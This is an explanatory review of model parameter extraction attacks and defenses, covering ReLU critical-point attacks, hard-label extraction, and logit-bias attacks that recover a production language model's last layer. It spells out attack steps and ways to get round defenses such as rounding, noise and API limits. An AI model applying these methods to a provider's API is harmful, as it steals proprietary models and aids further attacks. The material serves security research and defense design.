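# Defending AI Models Against Parameter Extraction: Output Rounding, API Restrictions and Their Limits

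## How a model's parameters can be recovered from its answers

Parameter extraction is an attack in which someone who can only query a machine-learning model computes its parameters from its answers. In a neural network, the parameters are the numbers, called weights and biases, that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters secret. Customers send inputs and receive outputs through an API (a programming interface), while the parameters stay on the company's servers. Secrecy protects the company's investment, since data and training are expensive. It also helps prevent other attacks, because someone who has the parameters can far more easily write messages that get past a spam filter or extract private training text from a language model.

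Much of the research comes from cryptography. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared a neural network to a cipher whose secret key is its parameters. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs. Nobody designs neural networks to withstand such an attacker, so the researchers thought it would be surprising if they did.

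### Exact copies, equivalent copies and imitations

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "model extraction" for any attack that aims to replicate a model's functionality, typically by training a substitute on the target's answers. This kind of training, called distillation, copies the target's behavior, but the substitute's parameters may be very different from the original's.

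The other extreme is an exact copy, with every stored number the same. For the networks in this literature, an attacker can never get one from answers alone. As Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, doubling all the weights and the bias going into one neuron and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. So does shuffling the neurons within a layer. The most an attacker can hope for is therefore a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same output as the original on every possible input even if its stored numbers differ.

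Distillation falls well short of recovering a model's parameters. Two models can agree on nearly every prediction and still have different parameters, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note about copies trained on labels in *Extraction meets Distillation*. Closing the gap with more data may not be feasible. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for networks with random weights, a broad class of learning methods needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth. However, distillation scales to larger models. Jagielski and colleagues ran their learning-based attack against an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary images, while their direct recovery of weights worked only on a two-layer network.

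A defender has to know whether the threat is distillation or parameter extraction, because a measure that stops one may have no effect on the other. Distillation works with ordinary inputs and fairly coarse answers, while parameter extraction depends on fine detail in how the output changes when the input changes slightly.

### Flat pieces and creases

That detail comes from the activation function. In a ReLU network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and its bias to get a number z, then outputs max(0, z). The neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise, in which case it outputs zero.

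Suppose an input moves only slightly, so that no neuron switches between the two states. Every active neuron then acts as a plain linear formula and every inactive one contributes nothing, so the whole network, however deep, collapses to

f(x) = Γx + β,

where Γ is the product of the weight matrices with the inactive neurons' rows set to zero. The function is flat there, in the sense that its slope does not change. Move further and some neuron's z passes through zero. An input where this happens is a critical point of that neuron. The slope changes abruptly, and the graph of the function has a crease.

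The slope changes at a crease because exactly one neuron switches while all the others stay as they were. If the attacker subtracts the slope on one side from the slope on the other, the other neurons' contributions cancel, leaving the switching neuron's weights multiplied by a single number that reflects how strongly that neuron influences the output.

### The 2020 attack, step by step

Take the smallest interesting case, a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

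f(x₁, x₂) = 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1).

The attacker knows the network's shape but none of the numbers in it, and sees only values of f.

The attacker searches for a critical point along a straight line through the input space. Suppose the attacker fixes x₂ = 1 and varies x₁. Near x₁ = 0 the output stays at 0. At x₁ = 3 the output is 12 and rises by 6 for each unit of x₁. Because the slopes differ, there must be at least one crease in between. Binary search finds it by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping any half whose ends still have different slopes. Carlini and colleagues found a shortcut, which is to extend the two straight lines until they cross. The lines y = 0 and y = 6x₁ − 6 cross at x₁ = 1, where both equal 0. A query at (1, 1) also returns 0, so the attacker accepts (1, 1) as a critical point. If the query returned a different value, the interval would contain more than one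 crease, and the attacker would continue halving it.

Next the attacker measures the gradient (the slope in each input direction) on both sides of (1, 1), using two queries a tiny distance apart for each slope. The gradient is (0, 0) on the inactive side and (6, −3) on the active side, so the jump is (6, −3), which points in the direction (2, −1).

Since z is zero at a critical point, the weights and the point's coordinates determine the bias. With weights (2, −1) and the point (1, 1), the equation is 2 − 1 + b = 0, so b = −1. The weights and bias, known up to a common scale and sign, form the neuron's signature.

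The formulas 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and max(0, 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3) describe the same function, so no query can distinguish them and an attacker cannot recover the factor of 3 separately. When researchers in this field report that they recovered parameters exactly, they mean up to rescalings and reorderings that leave the function unchanged.

The sign is harder to recover. A negative factor does change the function, because it swaps the active and inactive sides. The sign is clear in the example, where the output is zero on only one side, but less so in a larger network. If z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, the functions 3 max(0, z) and 3 max(0, −z) have the same crease and the same jump in gradient, and differ only by the linear term 3z, which other neurons could supply. Where a layer has few enough neurons compared with its inputs, Carlini and colleagues could work out inputs that push one neuron slightly above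 or below zero without changing the layer's other neurons. The push that leaves the output unchanged is toward the inactive side. For wider layers, they had to try every combination of signs, which takes 2ⁿ attempts for n neurons.

Once the attacker knows a layer completely, they can compute its outputs for any input, treat those outputs as the inputs of the next layer, and repeat the process. Recovery is harder after the first layer for two reasons. The search finds creases from all layers mixed together, and about half the neurons in the previous layer are inactive at any given critical point, so the weights attached to them have no effect and cannot be measured at that point.

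The attacker collects many critical points and compares the partial weights recovered from each. Suppose one point yields (2, −1, ?, 4) and another yields (−6, 3, 9, ?). Where both have entries, the second is −3 times the first, so both presumably belong to the same neuron, and together they give (2, −1, −3, 4). The attacker discards partial results that match no others, since they probably come from a deeper layer.

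### What the attacks have achieved

In the best-known result of the 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues extracted a network of about 100,000 parameters with a single hidden layer, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The extraction took under an hour and used 2^21.5 queries (about 3 million, or 30 per parameter). On any input in the tested region, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25, or about 3 × 10^−8. The earlier method of Jagielski and colleagues had a worst-case error of about 34 on a network of the same shape.

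None of the networks attacked in 2020 had more than three hidden layers, and the layers after the first were narrow, largely because the attacks had to search over signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that avoids this search. Its main technique, the neuron wiggle, nudges the input in a direction that changes one neuron's z a lot and the others' only a little. The change reaches the output if the neuron is active, but the ReLU blocks it if the neuron is inactive. A single test can mislead, so the researchers repeated it at about 200 critical points per neuron and combined the evidence. Their target network had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters, and it classified small color photographs from CIFAR-10. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core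 computer, whereas exhaustive search would have faced 2^256 combinations in each layer.

The experiment recovered the signs but took the signatures as given, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Navigating the Deep*. They added that the 2020 method could not have supplied those signatures, because in practice nobody had got it to work past the third hidden layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes it as extraction of a 1.2-million-parameter network.

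Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. The first was that the equations for a neuron's weights deep in a network often have many solutions, because they contain too few independent constraints. On one test network, only about 6% of the critical points in the fourth layer gave a unique answer. Intersecting the sets of solutions from pairs of points let the team use at least 90% of the points. The second cause was the mistaken assumption that matching results prove a neuron belongs to the layer under attack. Creases from deeper layers can also give results that match one another, so the team added tests to filter them out. They also combined two of the 2023 sign techniques.

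The result was the first polynomial-time attack to run from queries to finished copy without assuming any step, and it worked on networks with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each. On the MNIST version, the copy's relative error stayed below 0.00003 on about three quarters of the input region. The attack took less than two hours but needed close to 300 million queries for a network with fewer than 7,000 parameters. It used more than 40,000 queries per parameter, compared with 30 for the shallow network of 2020. With sixteen neurons per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer, where it recovered only 12 of 16 signatures, all of them imprecisely. The researchers name accumulated rounding error as the main limit.

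All the attacks above assume a known architecture, meaning the number and width of the layers, but hiding it does little to protect small networks. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess each layer's width, starting from one neuron, and identify the right guess by a characteristic change in the recovered numbers. They recovered both the architecture and the parameters of an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons in 44 minutes, using about 8 million queries. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did the same for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. There, the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights reveals the layer's design. The 2020 paper called the use of ReLU its only fundamental assumption,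 but attacks now exist for several related activation functions.

### What the attacker needs

Some requirements have proved harder to shed, and each is something a defender can try to take away.

These attacks depend first on precise outputs, because the attacker computes slopes by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which turns small errors in the answers into large errors in the result. Even with 64-bit arithmetic, Carlini and colleagues saw errors of about one in a million in the first layer grow to one in ten thousand in the second, enough to ruin the third without a special correction step. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) calls these attacks inapplicable to its larger convolutional models, which compute in 16 bits. Carlini and colleagues expected that added noise, or answers consisting only of a label, would easily break their 2020 attack as published, though later attacks work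 with labels alone.

The experiments also assume that the attacker can submit any list of real numbers. Liu and colleagues searched inputs with values from -1,000 to 1,000, far outside the range of real images. Every attack also relies on steps much smaller than the gap between neighboring brightness levels in an image file. A service that accepts only valid image files would block both the out-of-range inputs and the tiny steps, but none of these experiments measured how much this would hinder the attacks.

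The attacks also require many queries, from about 65,000 for the smallest of the 2020 networks, which had 210 parameters, to roughly 900 million for the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network of Liu and colleagues. Many of these queries lie along straight lines or cluster around a single point. Ordinary customers don't query a model this way, so a provider that monitors its traffic could look for these patterns.

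Finally, the neurons have to be distinguishable. The method reads one neuron's weights from one crease, then sorts thousands of these readings by neuron. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong when neurons have similar weights. If two of them switch within the same small step, the jump in gradient mixes their weights. If they switch at different places but their weights match in enough entries, the sorting step can merge them into one neuron that does not exist. A defender can try to prevent extraction by training the network to have similar neurons, which doesn't change the interface or the precision of the answers.

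## Returning less precise answers: rounding, noise and labels only

Extraction depends on tiny differences between precise outputs, so an obvious defense is to make the outputs less precise. A provider can round the numbers, add random noise to them, or return only the predicted class. Any of these should stop the 2020 attack as published. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and changes the attack to suit it, is harder to stop.

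### Rounding

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a course project at MIT, ran the code of the 2020 attack against nine small networks. With 64-bit outputs the attack succeeded on eight of them. With outputs rounded to N = 32 bits it succeeded on none. Here N bits means rounding to the nearest multiple of s = 2^(1−N), so 32 bits gives steps of about 5 × 10^−10, or roughly nine decimal places. The average output changed by about one part in 10^10, which no customer would notice. (The paper describes this error as below the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, but that arithmetic is accurate to about one part in 10^16.)

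The attack fails because it measures slopes with very small steps. Suppose the true slope is 6 and the provider rounds outputs to the nearest 0.01. Two queries 0.00002 apart have true outputs that differ by 0.00012, so the rounded outputs are usually identical and the estimated slope is 0. Occasionally the two outputs fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, and the estimate is 0.01 / 0.00002 = 500.

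The adapted attack takes wide steps instead. The attacker queries at a distance R on either side of a point and computes

slope ≈ (change in rounded output) / (2R).

Rounding moves each output by at most s/2, so the difference between two outputs is off by at most s and the slope by at most s/(2R). In the example, the slope is 6 and s = 0.01. With a probe radius of R = 0.1, the true change is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, or 120 rounding levels. The slope error is at most 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05, about 0.8% of the slope. The attacker then recovers the weights from jumps in the gradient, as in the 2020 attack.

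A wide probe only works if it stays within one flat piece of the function, because crossing a crease mixes two slopes. Noman and colleagues therefore choose R separately at each point. They enlarge the probe until it spans at least 64 levels, and shrink it if the output at the midpoint is not halfway between the outputs at the ends. If the flat piece is too small for 64 levels, they accept as few as four, where the error can reach 25%. As the rounding gets coarser, the probe has to get wider, and eventually the flat pieces are too small to hold it. More queries do not solve this problem. On their widest network, with 40 hidden neurons, the attack succeeded with 7.7 million queries at 32 bits but failed with 47.8 million at 8 bits.

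The table gives the results. The adapted attack's successes are out of six networks, each with one hidden layer. A dash means the paper gives no figure for that setting.

| Bits N | Rounding step s | Mean relative output error | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10^−10 | 10^−10 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^−6 | – | – | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 8 × 10^−6 | – | – | 5 of 6 |
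| 16 | 3 × 10^−5 | 5 × 10^−6 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 8 × 10^−3 | 10^−3 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

Noman and colleagues conclude from this that a defender needs 16 bits or fewer and that 8 bits is safe, but their own results do not support such a clear line. The attack succeeded against one of the six networks at 16 bits. In a single trial on a network with two hidden layers, it succeeded at both 16 and 8 bits and failed only at 4. The copy's average error in that trial was about 12% of the average output at 32 bits, 12% at 16 and 11% at 8. Since rounding to 16 or 8 bits did not increase the error, something else was probably limiting the attack. One trial is little evidence of how often the attack works at 8 bits, but it is enough to show that 8 bits is not reliably safe.

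However, the study set a low standard for success. It counted an extraction as useful if the copy's average error was less than half the size of the average output. The best copies at 32 bits had errors around 0.01%, but near the 18-bit threshold errors of 10% to 35% were common. The 2020 attack, which used precise outputs, was far more accurate. The study also measured error in the outputs, not the weights. Because the attack ends by fitting the output layer to the model's answers, a copy with inaccurate hidden weights can still score fairly well. The study therefore shows that fine rounding does not prevent approximate recovery, but leaves open whether exact parameters can be recovered from rounded outputs.

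Many providers round a model's weights to save memory, which is different from rounding its outputs. When Noman and colleagues rounded the weights to 16 bits and left the outputs precise, the original attack worked almost as well as before. It broke down only at 8 bits. A network with rounded weights still has flat pieces and creases, and an attacker who sees its precise outputs can measure them and recover the rounded weights, which are the ones the provider uses.

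Wide probes also defeat rounding in a different kind of attack. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) studied feed-forward blocks, which hold a large share of the parameters in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The blocks it studied use smooth activation functions, so there are no creases to find. The attacker instead measures how the output curves and uses this to work out the direction of each neuron's weights. Without a defense, the recovered directions had an average alignment of 0.92 to 0.94 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Rounding lowered this substantially, but widening the probe step brought it back to 0.92. The attacker must be able to feed arbitrary vectors into a single block and read its raw output. That might be possible where a provider splits a model across machines, but an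 ordinary API does not offer it.

### Noise

With random noise, the same query gets a slightly different answer each time. If the noise is independent from one answer to the next and averages to zero, an attacker can repeat the query and take the mean. Averaging n answers divides the noise's standard deviation by √n, so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001, a factor of 100, takes 100² = 10,000 queries.

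Averaging alone would therefore take far too many queries for the original attack, which relies on output differences of around 10^−11. Reducing noise of 0.01 to that level would take 10^18 repeats of every query. But an adaptive attacker can use wide probes here too. With a slope of 6 and R = 0.1, a single pair of noisy answers estimates the slope with a typical error of 0.01 × √2 / 0.2, or about 0.07, which is only 1.2% of the slope. Making the probe ten times wider reduces the error as much as repeating each query a hundred times, as long as the probe stays within one flat piece. When Hasan and Vassilev added Gaussian noise to their blocks' outputs, recovery fell sharply at the original step size, but a wider step restored the average alignment to 0.91.

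A provider can stop attackers from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by computing it from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same noise. The attacker can instead query many slightly different inputs within one flat piece and fit a straight line through the answers. Each input has its own noise, so the errors average out along the line much as they would over repeats. Giving nearby inputs the same noise doesn't help, because the shared part cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from another. Noise that doesn't average to zero would be harder to remove, but as Noman and colleagues point out, its effect on honest users is also harder to bound.

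Stochastic rounding combines rounding with noise. The model rounds up or down at random, with a probability that depends on where the true value lies between the two levels. For example, a true output of 0.237 comes back as 0.24 in 70% of answers and 0.23 in the other 30%. Noman and colleagues expect this to make their attack noisier, at least per query. But stochastic rounding is weaker than ordinary rounding against an attacker who can repeat queries. Ordinary rounding returns 0.24 every time, so repeating the query reveals nothing more. With stochastic rounding, the average of the answers approaches 0.237, and about 2,100 repeats reduce the typical error to 0.0001. A provider who chooses stochastic rounding therefore also has to limit the number of queries.

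Low-precision arithmetic inside the model can help an attacker. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that compute on a customer's data without revealing it to the provider. These systems often use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer of limited size. If a value exceeds the limit, it wraps around to the other end of the range. In a system that can hold values from −8 up to just under 8, a value of 8.1 becomes −7.9. This makes the output jump suddenly, even if the network's activation functions are smooth. Zhang and colleagues used these jumps to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth activations, and needed much less numerical precision than earlier attacks on such networks. A large jump remains visible after rounding that would hide a small change in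 slope, so a provider cannot assume that coarser internal arithmetic gives the same protection as coarser outputs.

### Labels only

The most severe restriction is the hard-label setting, in which the model returns only the predicted class. Several early extraction papers named it as a defense, since the attacker no longer has any output values to subtract. If a crease lies in a region where the model always returns "dog", the attacker sees the same label on both sides of it.

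The attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the top two classes tie and the label changes. The class scores are linear on each flat piece of the network, so the boundary there is flat too. The boundary bends where it crosses a crease, and the bend is a critical point of some neuron. To find one, the attacker uses binary search between two inputs with different labels to locate the boundary, then follows it until it changes direction. Further binary searches on each side of the bend give the boundary's orientation (the direction perpendicular to it).

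With numerical outputs, the difference between the slopes on the two sides of a bend gives the neuron's weights up to scale. With only labels, the attacker learns each side's orientation up to an unknown scale, so subtracting one orientation from the other may not give the weights. The weights must be some combination of the two orientations, and the attacker can find which one by using a second bend from the same neuron. Suppose the orientations are (1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) at one bend, and (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) at another. The only direction that both pairs can produce is (2, −1, 1), which equals (3, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) and also 2 × (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1). In networks with many inputs, pairs from different neurons almost never share a direction, so the attacker can use the same calculation to sort the bends by neuron.

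Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) published the first attack of this kind in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. It handled only two-class models and had to try combinations of boundary points and signs. The computation grows roughly as n × 2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers, which is about 2^23 steps for four neurons in one layer and about 2^114 for ten. The trained networks in the experiments had only two hidden neurons, and the attacks on them took about 1 million to 5 million queries.

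When a model returns only labels, the attacker gets precision from the inputs, by locating the decision boundary to many decimal places. On a network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 3s, Chen and colleagues tightened the tolerance of the binary search from 10^−12 to 10^−14. The largest error in any parameter fell from about 0.004 to 0.00003, while the number of queries rose by only 16%. Accepting only valid image files would prevent the attacker from setting inputs this precisely.

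*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial. To find a neuron's sign, the method follows the boundary away from a bend in both directions and measures how far it gets before a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. On the active side, the neuron adds to the changes in later layers, so the next bend usually comes sooner. A single comparison is often wrong, so the method takes a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron.

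Their target was a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, but an outsider could not have carried out the experiment. The researchers computed gradients from the network's actual parameters instead of measuring them through queries, and assumed that earlier layers were already known perfectly. They also did not count the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they estimated would take weeks with a simple implementation for the million or so bends in a real attack. They later added a demonstration that used only queries, but it targeted an artificial network with specially constructed weights that made the signs easy to find.

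*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) made the sorting step practical. Its method took about a minute to sort 2,000 bends, where the earlier one would have needed 847 hours. Using only labels, the method recovered the signatures in the first two layers of a trained MNIST network with 64 neurons per layer, and 26 of the 64 in the third. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion. The experiment did not recover the signs, which an attacker needs for a working copy.

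In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo completed the first extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). Their method for recovering a neuron's sign needs no extra queries. A neuron's weights contribute to the boundary's orientation only on the neuron's active side. The attacker can therefore compare the orientations already collected with the neuron's signature and see which side matches it more strongly over many bends. In a test with 50 bends per neuron and error-free data, this gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, compared with 337 for the earlier method.

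Ito and colleagues then attacked four networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Each had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were inactive on at least 99% of test inputs. The copies chose the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs, which look like static. Ito and colleagues don't report an agreement rate for real images. The recovered weights are stronger evidence that the copies are accurate, since after rescaling the largest error in any hidden neuron's weight vector was about 10^−5.

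Although the models were small, extracting the four-layer networks took 2^32.3 queries, or about 5.3 billion, and extracting the six-layer ones took 2^36.6, or about 106 billion. The six-layer networks have about 14,000 parameters, so the attack used around 7.5 million queries per parameter, compared with a little over 40,000 in Liu and colleagues' attack with numerical outputs. Nearly all the label queries were used to collect bends, because measuring a single orientation takes a separate binary search for almost every one of the 784 pixels. At 1,000 queries per second, extracting a six-layer network would take more than three years.

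Multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which one is highest. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore copy the model's decisions but cannot recover its confidence scores. The weights and biases of the hidden layers are not protected in this way, because they determine where the decision boundary bends. Withholding the scores means that extraction takes more queries, but the labels still contain the information needed. Wu and colleagues conclude that limits on output precision, including both rounding and label-only answers, do not generally prevent extraction. A provider who relies on these limits is depending on attackers being unable to make enough queries.

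## Restricting a language model's API and monitoring queries

The attacks described so far work on small networks that accept any list of numbers as input. A large language model accepts only text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). Carlini, Paleka and colleagues were the first to extract precise parameters from a language model that a company was selling. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. They used two ordinary API options, and most defenses proposed since then restrict one or both.

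### Why the last layer leaks

To choose the next token, a language model computes a hidden state, which is a list of h numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. This produces a score for each token, called a logit, and the model turns the logits into probabilities. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h, the model's width, is usually a few thousand, so the 100,000 logits depend on only a few thousand numbers.

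For example, a model might have three tokens and a width of two, with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) as the rows of W. The hidden state (2, 3) gives the logits (2, 3, 5), and (1, −1) gives (1, −1, 0). The third logit is always the sum of the first two, so every logit vector lies on a plane. An attacker can discover this without knowing anything about W. Once they have two independent logit vectors, they will find that every further one is a combination of those two, so the width must be two.

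Rounding errors mean that no answer is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore puts the answers into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how widely the answers spread in each independent direction. About h of these values are large and the rest are tiny, so the position of the sharpest drop gives the model's width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and got within one of the true width on five. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively used only 757 directions at its default precision.

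The same calculation gives the last layer, W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. For any invertible h × h matrix G, (WG)(G⁻¹x) = Wx, so a model with last layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹x gives the same logits as the original. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, W has about 410 million entries and the unknown matrix has about 17 million. The attacker therefore learns most of the information in the layer, but not the coordinates that the rest of the model uses.

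Language models normalize the hidden state before the last layer, so an attacker can in principle determine that layer's parameters up to rotations and reflections. However, the computation can grow as fast as h⁶, where h is the size of the hidden state, and Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it only on a model with 14 million parameters. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes how a provider could use this difficulty to verify that an output came from its model. Normalization makes a model's outputs lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, and no known method can feasibly produce outputs on that ellipse without the parameters.

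### How logit bias reveals the other logits

No commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs (logarithms of probabilities) for the five most likely tokens. It also offered logit bias, which let users add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word.

If z is a token's logit, its logprob is y = z − S, where S depends on all the logits together. The attacker takes the likeliest token, R, as a reference and adds a bias B to another token, i, that is large enough to bring it into the top five. Both logprobs now contain the same S, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

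z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

The paper prints the sign of B reversed. Suppose the logits are 10 and 2, and the attacker adds a bias of B = 12 to the second. The logits become 10 and 14, so the logprobs differ by −4. Adding 12 gives 8, the difference between the original logits.

Each query reveals four new logits, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by making the model repeat one token, so that each repetition served as a new prompt.

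OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five models. They extracted the last layer of ada (width 1,024) for $4 and that of babbage (width 2,048) for $12. OpenAI confirmed the widths. After the extracted weights were aligned with the real ones by an h × h matrix, where h is the width, the typical error was below 0.001. Measuring the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers chose not to extract those last layers, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

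At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the gpt-3.5-turbo widths, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of about 4,096, which cost under $1,000 to obtain. The singular values dropped at an index between 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and faulty answers can only raise the count.

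The last layer alone is not enough to run a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. However, the layer's width gives a rough idea of the model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

### What each restriction prevents

Carlini and colleagues warned OpenAI and Google before publishing, and both companies changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top logprobs. The paper does not describe Google's change. It does measure how well an attacker could recover logits from more restricted APIs:

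| What the API returns | Logit bias | Precision of recovered logits | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Wide range | 23.0 bits | 0.25 |
| Top logprob only | −1 or 0 | 6.1 bits | 1.0 |
| Chosen token only, one token searched at a time | Wide range | 7.2 bits | 10.0 |
| Chosen token only, many tokens searched at once | Wide range | 18.0 bits | 3.7 |

Removing logprobs deprives users of a measure of the model's confidence, but it does not stop the attack. The attacker sets the API to always return the highest-scoring token, then searches for the bias at which token i overtakes the original top token, R. If R has a logit of 10 and i has a logit of 2, a bias of 7 leaves R ahead and a bias of 9 puts i ahead, and further queries narrow the threshold to 8. Searching for many tokens at once recovers 18 bits but takes about 15 times as many queries as the attack with logprobs.

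A provider could offer both logit bias and logprobs but forbid using them in the same request. Users would lose little, but an attacker could still run the same search without logprobs. OpenAI's 2024 change has a similar weakness. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how an attacker can read the top token's logprob in one query and find another token's logprob by searching for the bias that makes the model choose it.

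Token choices can reveal the actual values of logits, which logprobs hide. The logits (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) give identical probabilities, and in exact arithmetic, adding the same bias to either pair would produce the same winner. But computers round, and the gap between neighboring floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two, so near 32 the sums can round differently for the two pairs and change the winner. Chen and Gong (2026) used this in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* to recover both values in a pair of logits, not only their difference, in at most 52 queries. From token choices alone, they also extracted the last layer of a small model with 512 tokens and a width of 64, again up to an unknown matrix. Subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias closes this leak but does not protect the differences between logits.

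Returning only the top logprob is not enough either, even if users can only lower a token's logit by 1. Lowering another token's logit makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the change reveals the other token's original probability. If the top token rises from 0.5 to 0.534, the other token had a probability of 0.1. The change is very small for unlikely tokens, so this attack recovers only about 6 bits.

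Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list of banned tokens. Users could still block unwanted words but could no longer promote others or make small adjustments. The researchers expected this to prevent their attack, but the previous calculation still works if the API recalculates logprobs after a ban. For example, if banning a token raises the top token's probability from 0.5 to 0.556, the banned token had a probability of 1 − 0.5/0.556, or about 0.1. A provider that adopts a block-list should therefore withhold logprobs as well.

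Removing logit bias altogether hurts users more, because developers use it to control generated text and imitate the effect of fine-tuning. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), for example, adapts a model by learning a fixed set of biases. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues judged that removal would work, since nobody knew how to recover full outputs without logit bias.

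*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's width using only the logprob of the token that the model generates. Its attack, NightVision, sends strange mixtures of scripts and symbols, which spread the model's probability across many possible next tokens, and samples each prompt up to a million times. Different prompts produce many of the same tokens, and the logprobs of these shared tokens fill a matrix whose spectrum indicates the width. Across 32 open models, the average error was 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve.

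NightVision recovers no weights and typically needs about 4 × 10^11 tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the logit-bias attack. At the price of $10 per million input tokens listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, an estimate would cost at least $4 million. Removing logprobs as well would block this method, but other clues to a model's size would remain, such as how many obscure facts it knows. Ellis and colleagues note that another 2026 method uses this clue.

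### Adding noise or changing the last layer

A provider can also change the logits instead of restricting the API. Carlini and colleagues added random noise to the logits they had recovered, keeping it fixed for each prompt so that an attacker could not average it out by repeating the query. More noise made the extracted layer less accurate. However, they did not measure how much the noise would degrade the model's text, so the experiment does not show whether any amount would protect the layer while keeping the text acceptable. Storing Llama-7B's weights at 4 or 8 bits instead of 16 did not help, because the attack still found the model's width with the same number of queries.

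Accidental variation in the API's outputs did not stop the attack either. Finlayson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's API returned slightly different probabilities for the same query, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They left two tokens unbiased in every query and used the difference between those tokens' logprobs to identify which version had produced each response. They estimated that, with four versions, getting a full set of probabilities would take 133,000 queries instead of 25,000.

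A provider could also add a nonlinear step and a second matrix after the last layer, so that the logits no longer lie in such a small space. The new intermediate layer would have to be wider than the vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens, the final matrix alone would need more than 10 billion weights. Finlayson and colleagues cite existing architectures that avoid the bottleneck, but switching to one means training a new model.

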